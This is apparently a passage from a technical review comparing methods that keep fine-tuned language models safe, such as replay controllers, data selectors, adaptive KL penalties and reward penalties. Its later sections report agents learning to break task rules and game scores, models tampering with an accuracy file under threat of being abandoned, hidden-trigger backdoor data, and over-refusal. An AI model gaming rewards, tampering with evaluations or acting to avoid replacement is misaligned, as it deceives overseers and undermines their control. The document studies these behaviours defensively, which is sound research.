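The ablations suggest that the timing of replay matters. When Shihab and colleagues fixed the mixture at its average over training, accuracy fell from 66.9 to 63.2 and the safety score from 85.8 to 79.0. Both are slightly below InsCL's results, so the controller's whole advantage over InsCL seems to depend on varying the mixture during training.

Accuracy and safety also fell when the controller's input left out recent changes in loss, as the earlier ablation table shows. Without them, the controller would receive the same input at a given level of safety loss whether the loss was rising or falling, although only a rising loss calls for more replay.

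Replacing normalised losses with raw ones did slightly more damage. This could be because the controller had adapted to a small model's losses, which tend to be higher, and then responded wrongly to those of a large model. But raw losses also make different datasets hard to compare within a single model. Testing both versions of the controller on the small proxy model would show how much of the drop comes from the change of model.

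The size of the proxy matters too. A controller trained on the 160M model reached an accuracy of 63.8 on LLaMA-3-8B, only 0.3 points above InsCL, even though that proxy's rank correlation with the 6.9B model was 0.81. A correlation that looks high may therefore bring almost no practical benefit. The 410M proxy raised accuracy to 66.9 and the 1.4B proxy to 67.5, but training a controller on the 1.4B proxy took 3.5 times as much compute as on the 410M proxy.

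### Using the same controller on other models

Shihab and colleagues also used the controller learned on the 410M proxy with Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B. Pythia-6.9B is in the same model family as the proxy, while Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B come from other developers.

| Target | Accuracy with random replay | Accuracy with ProxyMix | Reduction in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 55.6 | 63.4 | 8.1 |
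| LLaMA-3-8B | 57.6 | 66.9 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.8 | 65.1 | 10.7 |

The gain was smallest within Pythia, the proxy's own family, so the controller doesn't seem to depend on details of those models. This is encouraging for using one controller on several targets. By the paper's figures, training the controller and using it for all three models would take the equivalent of 4.4 target runs, or about 1.5 per model.

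Random replay is a weak baseline, though. On LLaMA-3-8B, InsCL gained 5.9 of the same 9.3 points without any controller training. The paper gives no InsCL results for Mistral or Pythia, so we don't know how much the transferred controller improves on a good heuristic there. It also reports no safety scores for those two models, and safety behaviour might transfer less well than accuracy because models from different developers start with different refusal behaviour.

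### Transferring the data instead of the controller

A small model can also help choose training data for a larger one, without a controller being transferred between them. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* sorts a dataset into 64 clusters of similar examples. A learning agent adds one cluster at a time until it has selected about 5 per cent of the data. After each addition, a 600M model is trained on a sample of the selection, and the agent's reward is based on how much that model's validation loss improves. A 1.5B model is then trained on the final selection.

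The results varied by dataset. On MetaHate, which asks a model to label posts as hate speech or not, training on the best selection gave 94.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 for the full dataset. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best selection reached 57.6 per cent and the full dataset 64.8. The paper compares seven ways of learning the selection, and the best one differed by dataset. On MetaHate it was a search guided by predicted rewards, although one version of PPO also beat the full dataset. Choosing the best one by its test score makes the method look better than it would if a developer had to choose in advance.

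These experiments also suggest that a larger proxy isn't always better. With one version of PPO, the 1.5B model reached 73.1 per cent on MetaHate when the 600M model guided the selection, and 88.0 per cent when a 125M model did.

The method chooses one fixed subset for one task, so it can't respond when an earlier skill starts to decline. It also doesn't measure safety, since a model can become better at recognising hate speech and still write it on request.

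### A bandit that learns during the target's own run

Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DynamixSFT*, avoid the proxy altogether. They treat the choice of dataset as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to find out which slot machines pay best while still playing them. Every 50 steps, the program takes a trial gradient step on a small batch from each dataset, measures how much the loss on that batch falls, and undoes the step. The reward for dataset $k$ is the relative fall:

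$$r_k = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{before}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{after}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{before}}},$$

averaged over the examples. If the loss on a batch of refusals falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and the loss on a batch of code from 1.00 to 0.98, the rewards are 0.05 and 0.02, so refusals get a larger share. The program rescales the rewards across datasets and keeps a running average $Q_k$. It then samples each dataset with probability

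$$p_k = (1-u)\,\frac{q_k\, e^{bQ_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{bQ_j}} + \frac{u}{K}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the dataset's share of the whole collection, $b$ controls how strongly the rewards change the shares, and $K$ is the number of datasets. The last term guarantees each dataset a minimum share, so the program never drops a dataset that might become useful later.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Tülu collections. With the 19 datasets of Tülu 3, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63.1 over ten benchmarks using the method and 61.6 using sampling in proportion to dataset size. The improvement is small but seems reliable, since the standard deviation over three runs was below 0.25 points.

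They put the extra computation at 12.7 per cent, counting one forward pass for each dataset at every update. But the reward compares two losses, and the trial step also needs a gradient. If the program takes a separate trial step for each dataset, the extra computation would be closer to 50 per cent, which is still less than the 140 per cent that ProxyMix adds to its first target run, according to its paper.

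All the datasets are available from the start in this method, so the experiments don't test forgetting across stages. The reward could partly work for replay. When a model begins to forget its refusals, the loss on refusal examples rises and a training step on them may quickly reduce it, so the bandit would sample them more. But the reward for a step on code depends only on the change in code loss, so it stays the same even if that step weakens refusals.

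About 110,000 of the roughly 930,000 examples in Tülu 3 come from three datasets on refusals and harmful requests. None of the ten benchmarks tests refusal, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the new mixture improved or damaged safety behaviour. With the reported settings, the minimum share guarantees these three datasets together only about 5 per cent of the training data, compared with 12 per cent under proportional sampling.

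### Testing mixtures by averaging adapters

In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue against using a separate small model as a proxy, because it may learn differently from the large one and developers of open models often don't release a matching small version. Their method, OP-Mix, uses the model that is about to be trained. When a new dataset arrives, OP-Mix trains two short LoRA adapters from the current model, one mostly on the new data and one mostly on the old. It then averages the adapters in nine proportions, raising the first adapter's share from 10 to 90 per cent in steps of 10. Each average stands in for a model trained on the corresponding mixture. OP-Mix measures the losses of each average and fits a curve through the nine results. It then chooses the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss, after adding a small penalty for mixtures that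 are far from uniform, and trains the full model on it.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use, then science, then medicine. OP-Mix reached an average accuracy of 60.0 per cent. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from answers it generates itself, reached 60.2 per cent but used about 20 times as much compute. Combining the two gave 61.9 per cent. In a separate test on raw text with models of up to 530 million weights, OP-Mix's loss averaged 0.9 per cent above that of the best mixture found by trying many. The loss with a fixed replay share of 10 per cent was within 2.9 per cent of that mixture's.

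OP-Mix also achieved 5 to 6 per cent better perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) than OLMix, which chooses a mixture using a separate 20M model. This supports the OP-Mix paper's argument about small models, but it doesn't test ProxyMix, because OLMix picks one mixture in advance, whereas the ProxyMix controller receives the large model's own losses throughout training.

OP-Mix would need changes before anyone used it to protect safety behaviour. At each stage it chooses only the balance between old and new data, and keeps the old datasets in the same proportions to each other. Suppose a model is trained on safety, code, writing and mathematics in turn, and old data make up 30 per cent of each stage after the first. Safety examples then make up 30 per cent of the code stage, 9 per cent of the writing stage and 2.7 per cent of the mathematics stage, which is less than one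 example per batch of 32 on average. The experiments measured perplexity and task accuracy but not refusals, so they wouldn't have detected the effect of this decline.

Both problems seem fixable. The program could train a third adapter on safety data and choose its share separately. The method also lets the developer weight several performance measures, which could include the safety score. Judging 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts for nine averaged models would take 3,600 answers per stage, and a third adapter would require more combinations. The results would come from the large model itself, so the developer would not have to assume that a small model forgets the same things. But they would be reliable only if an averaged model refuses about as often as one trained on the mixture, and Hu and colleagues checked the averages only against losses.

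## Letting safety signals act on the model's own training

A replay controller can change only how much of each dataset the model trains on. Other methods let the safety signal affect training more directly. In rising order of influence, they use the signal to select individual training examples, change the loss on each batch, correct the model's own answers, or compute part of the model's reward. Giving the signal more influence can prevent damage that a better dataset mixture would not, but it also makes errors in the signal more harmful.

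### Choosing examples by their effect on safe answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give every example in the fine-tuning data a weight. They look for the weights that leave the fine-tuned model with the lowest loss on a separate set of safe answers. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains another:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega); z^i_{\text{safe}}\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z^j).$$

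The inner problem, on the right, trains the model $\theta$ on $N$ task examples $z^j$ with weights $\sigma_j$. The outer problem adjusts the numbers $\omega$, which a softmax converts into the weights, so that the trained model predicts $M$ safe answers well.

An exact solution would require a full fine-tuning run for every set of weights, so the program adjusts the weights while it trains. It starts with two copies of the safety-tuned model. At each step, one copy ($\theta$) trains on a safe example and a weighted task example, and the other ($\hat\theta$) trains on the task example alone. The program then compares their losses on the task example:

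$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\big[\ell(\theta; z^j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z^j)\big]\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

Suppose a task example explains how to break into a house. The copy that also trains on safe answers might have a loss of 2.0 on it, while the other copy has a loss of 0.8. This positive gap suggests that the example conflicts with the safe data, so its weight falls. If the losses on a recipe are 0.9 and 1.0 respectively, its weight rises slightly. At the end, the program ranks the examples by weight, and the developer fine-tunes the safety-tuned model on, for example, the top 80 per cent.

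A second copy of the model takes a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues used a simpler version of the method in their experiments. It drops the second copy and lowers an example's weight in proportion to the first copy's loss on that example. They justify this by assuming that a large model could fit every task example almost perfectly, which would make the second copy's loss close to zero. Taken literally, that assumption makes selection pointless, because a model that fits every example perfectly solves the inner problem whatever the example weights are.

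The simpler version makes more sense as a rule of thumb for dropping examples that a model trained partly on safe data still predicts badly. However, it would treat a harmful answer and a difficult proof alike if both had a loss of 2.0. The version with two copies could separate them, because the proof would have a high loss under both copies.

### How much the selection helps

For the main test, Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 instruction examples from the Orca collection with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. They fine-tuned models on different selections from this mixture and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of it. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained on a selection when the instructions were harmful.

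| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Merlinite 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Random 80% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Whole mixture plus safety examples | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| SEAL's 80% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| SEAL's 80% plus safety examples | 77.3% | 64.9% |

On Merlinite, adding 2 to 3 per cent of safety examples was about as good as SEAL and requires no selector. Using both was best for both models. GPT-4's comparisons don't measure how many answers were harmful, since GPT-4 can prefer the less harmful of two bad answers.

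The test was also easier than real use. Clean examples made up almost exactly 80 per cent of the mixture, so the share of examples to keep was set correctly from the start, whereas a developer would have to guess it. The safe answers were another 112,000 examples from Orca, with no special focus on refusals, so the selector could have done well just by recognising Orca's style.

Training the selector adds considerable time, but the selector can be a small model. Training one based on Pythia-2.8B took 14 hours, and fine-tuning Merlinite on the best 20 per cent of the data took another 3, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on everything. The selected data raised the average win rate on two safety tests by 14.5 points. A random 20 per cent raised it by 15.2 points in 3 hours, which fits Bach and colleagues' finding that training on less data itself protects safety. Selection helped much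 more when it kept 80 per cent of the data, raising the win rate by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on the selector's model, compared with 5.0 for a random 80 per cent.

SEAL helped very little on ordinary data. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Orca examples without the unsafe ones, the average win rate over three tests was 51.5 per cent with SEAL and 50.8 per cent with random selection. Random selection did slightly better on harmful instructions alone. But the "safe" data in this comparison came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, the collection that weakened Llama 2's refusals in the 2023 experiments. Using real refusals as the safe data might have given a better result.

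### A version for medical advice

Training data for a medical model can be unsafe even when every question is harmless. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 patients' questions with doctors' replies from an online consultation service. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the replies for patient safety and put only 27.7 per cent in the two safest of five categories. One patient had a painful, swollen neck after dental treatment and asked about flying and diving the next day. The doctor saw no reason to postpone the trip and prescribed specific doses of an antibiotic and painkillers.

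Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 replies. Clinicians checked 25,000 of these, which became the safe dataset. The selector had to choose from a pool of the other 20,000 rewritten replies and 5,000 unsafe originals.

The main change to SEAL concerns the spread of the weights. In a repeat of the Orca test, 5 per cent of the examples had received 42 per cent of the total weight. Most of the others had weights close to zero, which makes their ranking unreliable. Shi and colleagues therefore add an entropy term to the outer loss:

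$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the total weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. For four examples with equal weights the sum is −1.39. If one of them has 97 per cent of the weight and the others 1 per cent each, it is −0.17. Because training lowers the loss, the term favours equal weights. With $\lambda$ at 1, the top 5 per cent of examples held only 13 per cent of the weight.

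The next table gives the share of safe answers to 466 patient questions, followed by a score for the quality of medical answers on a separate test.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.3% / 15.1 | 79.8% / 30.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9% / 14.6 | 81.8% / 31.2 |
| SEAL's 80% | 64.7% / 18.9 | 82.6% / 31.3 |
| With the entropy term, 80% | 69.3% / 19.0 | 85.6% / 31.8 |

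The entropy version leads SEAL by 4.6 points on one model and 3.0 on the other. Those differences would have standard errors of about 3.1 and 2.4 points if the readings were independent. Every run also used the same random seed, so the lead isn't firmly established, though it may be real because it appears in both models. Removing a random fifth of the data raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points but left the proportion of unsafe replies about the same.

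The experiment also shares both of the Orca test's advantages. The 80 per cent cut-off exactly matches the share of rewritten replies, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote both those replies and the safe data, following the same instructions. A selector that recognised the model's prose would therefore have found most of the right examples.

The share of safety data in the final training mattered far more than the choice of selector. Shi and colleagues combined the safe and selected replies, then mixed them in different proportions with 50,000 unscreened ones. Llama gave 38.0 per cent safe answers with only unscreened replies, 55.6 per cent with an even mixture and 74.7 per cent with only safety data. Its medical quality scores for the same three mixtures were 19.9, 21.3 and 19.8. A replay controller sets this kind of proportion, so a developer could use the selector to clean the safety data and a controller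 to decide how much of it to replay.

Over-refusal got little attention. The safety test counts a refusal as the safest answer, so a model could score perfectly by refusing every question. Most answers fell in the second-safest category, cautious general information, so the gains probably don't come from blanket refusals.

One complete run took 7.3 GPU-hours for Llama and 8.4 for Qwen. The human review took much more work, because five clinicians reviewed 25,000 replies in three rounds, or about 75,000 readings.

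### A stronger penalty on risky batches

A selector makes its choice before the final training, and an example is either in or out. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, keep all the data but limit how much the model can change on the risky parts. Their loss combines ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t.$$

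Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the safety-tuned model it started from, and $s_t$ is a risk score between 0 and 1. If $\beta_t$ can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch of recipes with a risk score of 0.05 gets a $\beta_t$ of 0.14, so the model trains almost normally. A batch about burglary with a score of 0.9 gets a $\beta_t$ of 0.82, so the loss mostly rewards staying close to the safety-tuned model.

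The score comes from one of two "critics". The first, which needs less compute, is a logistic regression that uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything, to estimate the probability of a harmful answer. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, this kind of classifier ranked them correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The second is a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, which rates answers written by the original model and by the model in training.

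Goel and colleagues are inconsistent about when the scoring happens. They describe the judge as rating each batch just before the loss calculation, but in their appendix the program computes all the scores once before training. Only scoring each batch during training could respond to changes in the model.

They compared the method with constrained fine-tuning (Qi and colleagues, 2024), which holds the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens steady. The table gives attack success rates for two of their five models after training on different kinds of data.

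| Training data | Model | Before | Ordinary | Constrained | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 19.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Hidden trigger, tested with it | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 91.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
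| | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 93.3% | 46.0% | 13.0% |
| Hidden trigger, tested without it | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0% | 3.3% | 11.0% | 12.3% |

With openly harmful data, the fixed constraint already prevented most of the damage. The adaptive penalty was most useful on the hidden-trigger dataset. Half of that dataset paired harmful prompts with refusals, and the other half paired harmful prompts containing a secret phrase with harmful answers.

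The "obedient agent" data contain nothing openly harmful, so they resemble ordinary fine-tuning data more closely, and the method barely helped Qwen on them. The formula suggests that this is because $\beta_t$ stays near its minimum when the critic's risk estimate is low, so the model trains almost without protection. The same would apply to the one-word answers in Dolly that did so much damage in Bach and colleagues' experiments. For such data, the developer has to rely on $\beta_{\min}$, which is an ordinary fixed penalty.

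The last row of the table shows another limitation. Ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen safer on prompts without the trigger, because the model learned from the 150 refusals in the data. With the adaptive penalty, it learned much less from them. As Goel and colleagues describe the two critics, neither rates the answer in the dataset, so a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt would get the same penalty. Rating the dataset's answers too would fix this.

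A critic that can recognise harmful training examples could also filter them out, but none of the methods in the comparison does this. The adaptive penalty would have to outperform this simpler filter to justify its added complexity. It might, because the KL term also uses the harmful prompts to preserve the original refusals.

### Correcting the model's own answers

The methods so far use the answers in a dataset. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, also have the model write its own answers during fine-tuning and train it on their safety scores. For each training prompt $x$, the model writes four answers $\hat y_i$, and another language model scores each from 0 to 1. The update to the weights then follows the gradient

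$$-(1-w_x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,w_x\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_i\mid x).$$

The left-hand part is ordinary training on the dataset's answer $y$. The right-hand part is a policy gradient, which makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. $\hat A_i$ is the difference between an answer's score and the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 have an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The values of $\hat A_i$ are then 0.69, 0.69, −1.71 and 0.34, so the update mainly discourages the answer that scored 0.2.

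The gate $w_x$ sets the balance between the two parts for each prompt. It should be close to 0 when all four answers score well, and larger when the average is low or the scores disagree. At the published settings, the published formula gives negative weights instead, so it is better to take the gate from working code.

When all four answers are equally bad, their scores all equal the average, so the policy gradient is zero. If the average is below 0.3 and the standard deviation is below 0.15, the program therefore trains the model on a refusal instead. The scoring model helps write a refusal that suits the prompt. Training on these refusals proved more robust than training on a standard phrase when Bhatt and colleagues supplied the first words of a harmful answer.

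They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 5,000 Alpaca examples, some of which they replaced with harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary | Constrained | Feedback-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 52.3% | 34.3% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 68.3% | 34.9% |

On clean data, constrained fine-tuning was slightly safer than feedback-guided training and needed no scoring, but its answers had a lower average quality score (68.7 compared with 76.7). The feedback became much more valuable as the share of harmful data grew.

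The results for constrained fine-tuning show why numbers from different papers are hard to compare. Two groups used the same loss on Llama-3.2-3B. Goel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.7 per cent after training only on harmful examples, while Bhatt and colleagues measured 32.7 per cent even though only a tenth of their training data was harmful. The datasets, training settings and judges differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

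About a third of the feedback-guided model's answers remained harmful on the poisoned data. This may be partly because the gate depends on the model's current answers. If the model still refuses a harmful prompt, it gets high scores, so the gate stays low and the program trains the model on the dataset's harmful answer at nearly full strength. The correction begins only after the model's own answers have got worse. A gate that also scored the dataset's answer could act earlier.

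Replacing the gate with a fixed weight $\lambda$ worked badly. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the model stayed harmful, and at 10 training became unstable and answer quality collapsed. The weights in a replay controller's reward can also be badly chosen, but the result is a poor mixture of data, and the language model still trains on well-formed answers.

### A penalty in the model's reward

A safety signal has the most influence when the model trains entirely on a reward that contains it. Shen (2026) studied this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Safety here means obeying a task's rules, such as a limit on calls to a paid service, rather than refusing harmful requests. This kind of safety matters for any fine-tuned model that will act on a user's behalf.

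Shen built tasks that an agent can finish within the rules, although breaking them earns more. One group of agents trained on the task reward alone. Another received

$$R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, I,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 1. The penalty has to exceed the most that an agent can gain by cheating. Suppose the best result within the call limit earns 0.60 and the best result beyond it earns 0.95. A penalty of 0.3 leaves cheating ahead, at 0.65. A penalty of 1 reduces it to 0.05 below zero.

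Training on the task reward alone quickly taught the starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, to cheat. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, but after 128 updates the agent gained reward by breaking the rules in 97.9 per cent of its attempts at a task with a call limit. Cheating also appeared on tasks where the starting model had not cheated in any recorded attempt.

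Agents that earned higher rewards didn't always get more done. Under the call limit they did, by making unauthorised calls, but in a software repair task the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the repairs got worse.

On 32 new tasks whose requirements changed as the agent worked, agents trained with the penalty finished without breaking a rule 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for agents trained on the task reward alone. Both groups completed all the work. The safer agents had trained on tasks with resource limits, so some of what they learned carried over to different rules. But they presumably still broke a rule in about one attempt in nine. Adding the penalty after an agent had already learned to cheat only partly fixed the problem, which is a good reason to include it from the start.

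Shen also checked for something like over-refusal, because an agent could avoid every penalty by never using the paid service, just as a chat model could by refusing everything. So some tasks came in two versions that differed only in how much the agent was allowed to do. The safety-trained agents adapted when they were allowed to do more.

These results depend on a program that records every action and detects every violation. If it caught only 30 per cent of violations, the average penalty for cheating in the example above would be 0.3, and cheating would again increase the agent's reward. A judge that missed harmful answers would weaken the penalty in the same way. The penalty is also the same for one violation as for twenty, so an agent that has already broken a rule loses no more reward by breaking others.

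### Risky actions that the reward doesn't ask for

An accurate penalty doesn't cover everything a model might do during training. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined reinforcement learning on programming problems, where the training system runs the code the model writes. The reward depended only on solving the problems. The researchers added background information to the prompt, for example that a file recorded the model's accuracy and that developers might abandon a model that did poorly. They checked whether any of the model's programs did something harmful, such as changing that file.

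Given only this background and no hint of what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took at least one risky action in 74.4 per cent of training runs. Qwen3-8B did so in 21.7 per cent, or 5.8 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. In the scenarios about tampering with recorded results, Qwen3-8B without reasoning took at least one risky action in every run.

These are rates for whole runs, so they don't mean that most programs were harmful. If a run contained 10,000 programs and one in 7,300 did something risky, about three-quarters of runs would contain at least one. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to be tempting. Still, one successful change to a file of safety scores could mislead everyone who relies on it. Developers should keep those scores, and the program that calculates them, on a machine that the model's code can't reach.

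A replay controller avoids most of this risk because the language model learns from written examples and the training system doesn't need to run code the model writes. The risk returns if the safety validation set includes tasks in which the model uses tools.

### Costs and room for error compared with a replay controller

| Method | Main extra work | Safety material | Treatment of over-refusal |
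|---|---|---|---|
| Replay controller | Hundreds of runs on a small model | Examples to replay and a validation set | Subtracted in the reward |
| Two-level selection (Shen and colleagues; Shi and colleagues) | Training a selector | Tens of thousands of safe answers | No separate measurement |
| Adaptive penalty (Goel and colleagues) | Original model's predictions and a risk score for the training data | A judge, or labelled prompts for a classifier | Tends to keep the original model's level |
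| Feedback-guided training (Bhatt and colleagues) | Four new answers per prompt, each with a score | A judge | Depends on the judge |
| Penalty in the reward (Shen) | Full reinforcement learning | Tasks with rules a program can check | Paired tasks with wider permission |

Judging answers can be the largest cost. Feedback-guided training on 5,000 prompts requires 20,000 scores for each pass over the data. A controller that uses 9,600 judged answers per run, as in the earlier four-stage example, needs 1.9 million over 200 training runs. These answers are short and come from a small model, but that doesn't make them cheaper to judge. The trained controller can choose mixtures without a judge, so the cost is easier to justify if a developer plans to use the controller many times.

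The methods also differ in how easily training can satisfy the signal without preserving safety behaviour. A selector can only keep or drop examples, so its most likely error is choosing them by style. A replay controller has little scope for error of this kind because it can adjust only a few proportions. The adaptive penalty pulls the model towards a fixed earlier version, so new wording brings no reward, but the method is vulnerable to a risk score that is too low. Feedback-guided training and a reward penalty are the easiest to satisfy without preserving safety behaviour, because the model can adapt its answers to weaknesses in the scoring.

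For clean data such as code or school mathematics, the evidence favours simple protections, because SEAL gained almost nothing on ordinary data and constrained fine-tuning was slightly safer than the feedback-guided method. A provider that accepts customers' uploads has more reason to score individual examples, and should first try removing the harmful ones. A reward penalty makes most sense for agents that are already being trained with reinforcement learning, if a program can check whether they follow the rules.

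## When the safety signal is available only some of the time

A safety score can be missing from a reward for several reasons. A company might not write its rules on medical advice until training reaches a medical stage. A judge might score answers only every 200 gradient steps, although the replay controller chooses a new mixture every 50. Some training examples, such as a question about the capital of France, give the model nothing to refuse. These cases all leave the same empty field in the training records but need different treatment. The program should not apply rules to decisions made before they were written, should not count an unmeasured score as good or bad, and should apply a safety reward only to examples that call for one.

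### Safety rules that arrive at a later stage

Future-task leakage is the use of information about a later stage to make decisions in an earlier one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on chat, then code, then a new set of safety rules, and finally mathematics. A controller with access to the safety validation loss during the code stage might replay more chat examples because some contain polite refusals. The model would then be better prepared for the safety stage, and the controller would do well in a published comparison. In real use, the controller couldn't do this because the developer wouldn't have written the safety rules yet. Shihab and colleagues regard a method that uses later-stage information in this way as solving a curriculum problem, where someone plans the best use of material they already know.

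ProxyMix hides later stages from the controller's input, actions and reward. The input has a slot for every task in the sequence, with zeros in the slots for future tasks. Datasets from later stages get a share of zero. The forgetting penalty covers only earlier tasks, and the reward includes the safety score $S$ only once safety validation data exist.

Zero can replace a missing loss in the controller's input only because the controller also receives the stage number. A normalised loss of zero usually means that a task's loss is at its running average, so without the stage number the controller couldn't distinguish an average loss from a missing one.

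A developer can include the safety score $S$ in the reward from the first decision if the model was already safety-tuned before the first stage. For example, a company that downloads a chat model and teaches it to program knows from the beginning which behaviour it wants to keep, so it can write its harmful and harmless prompts before training starts, without using anything from a later stage. If a later stage changes the rules, for example by allowing the model to discuss drug doses with doctors, the company should leave prompts for the new rules out of the score until that stage. Scoring the old and new prompts separately would prevent a jump in $S$ caused only by the change of test.

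None of the five sequences that Shihab and colleagues used tests a safety signal that arrives late. Only one has a safety stage, and it comes first. The other four may have used a safety score throughout. One sign of this is that removing the safety term lowered the average safety score over all five sequences by 7.4 points. If each sequence had its own controller and only one of them used the term, that sequence's score would have had to fall by 37 points, to about 48. That seems unlikely, because the average with no replay at all was 54.7.

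### Whether masking is enough

Shihab and colleagues list a leakage-control analysis among their contributions, and their discussion of the ablations mentions a controller whose input included future tasks. But the ablation table has no row for that controller, so readers can't tell how much the information about future tasks helped.

The missing result matters because a masked controller might still learn about later stages. If all 200 training runs follow the same order, the controller can learn what usually happens next from the stage number in its input, without any data from the next task.

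It can do so because PPO credits each decision with both immediate and later rewards. The discount factor is 0.99, so rewards count over roughly the next $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ decisions, or 5,000 gradient steps. That is more than four times the 1,200 steps in a run with four stages of 300 steps.

Suppose the stages are code, chat, safety and mathematics, in that order, with six decisions in each, and the reward contains no safety score during the first two stages. If an early choice keeps $S$ higher by 0.10 throughout the last two stages, it adds 0.05 to each of the last 12 rewards when $\beta$ is 0.5. Discounted back to the first decision, this gain is 0.50, about as much as the reward for one decision in the earlier worked example. So although masking removes the safety score from an early decision's immediate reward, later safety scores still count towards the discounted total that PPO uses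 to evaluate that decision.

This is an inference from the method's design, and the published results neither confirm it nor rule it out. The early increase in safety replay during the writing stage fits this explanation, but small changes in the losses could also have caused it. Shihab and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a single controller on all five sequences. If they did, the stage number alone wouldn't identify the next task, and the effect would be weaker.

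Learning the order does no harm if the developer always runs the same stages. But if the developer doesn't know what will come next, tests on the familiar order would make the controller look better than it is. Shihab and colleagues don't report testing the trained controller on a sequence absent from its training, which would be the direct test. They did use it on other language models, but that doesn't show how it would perform with an unfamiliar order.

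A developer could also shuffle the tasks between training runs. The controller would then have no single order to memorise, but it could still learn that more training usually follows, which is useful for any sequence. Ignoring all rewards after the current stage ends would block the leak more completely, but the controller would then not be rewarded for preparing the model for damage in later stages.

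### Why a missing score is not a zero

Even with a safety policy in place from the start, a developer may not want the expense of measuring $S$ at every decision. The program then needs a rule for decisions without a reading. Zero is the obvious default, but its effect depends on whether safety enters the reward as a bonus or as a penalty. Suppose the true score is 0.8:

| Safety term | Reward if measured | Reward if missing counts as zero | What the reward favours |
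|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of $S$ | 0.8 | 0 | Getting measured |
| Penalty of $1 - S$ | −0.2 | 0 | Avoiding measurement |

If every decision has a reading, the bonus and the penalty differ by exactly 1 each time, so they favour the same choices in runs of fixed length. They create opposite incentives only when readings are missing. The bonus then gives an unmeasured model the same reward as one that refuses nothing, while the penalty gives it the same reward as a perfectly safe one.

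The difference affects what the controller learns whenever its choices influence whether a measurement happens. They have no influence on a fixed schedule, but they would if a developer saved money by judging answers only when the safety validation loss rises sharply. With the bonus, the controller would then earn 0.8 for letting the loss rise enough to trigger a measurement. The penalty would instead give it a reason to keep the loss just below the trigger, even if refusals were weakening in ways the loss doesn't reflect.

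A language model trained directly on a safety reward has more ways to influence how its safety is measured. If a judge can't label a garbled or unfinished answer and the program records a zero, penalizing unsafe answers would encourage the model to write garbled or unfinished ones whenever its normal answers risked a bad score.

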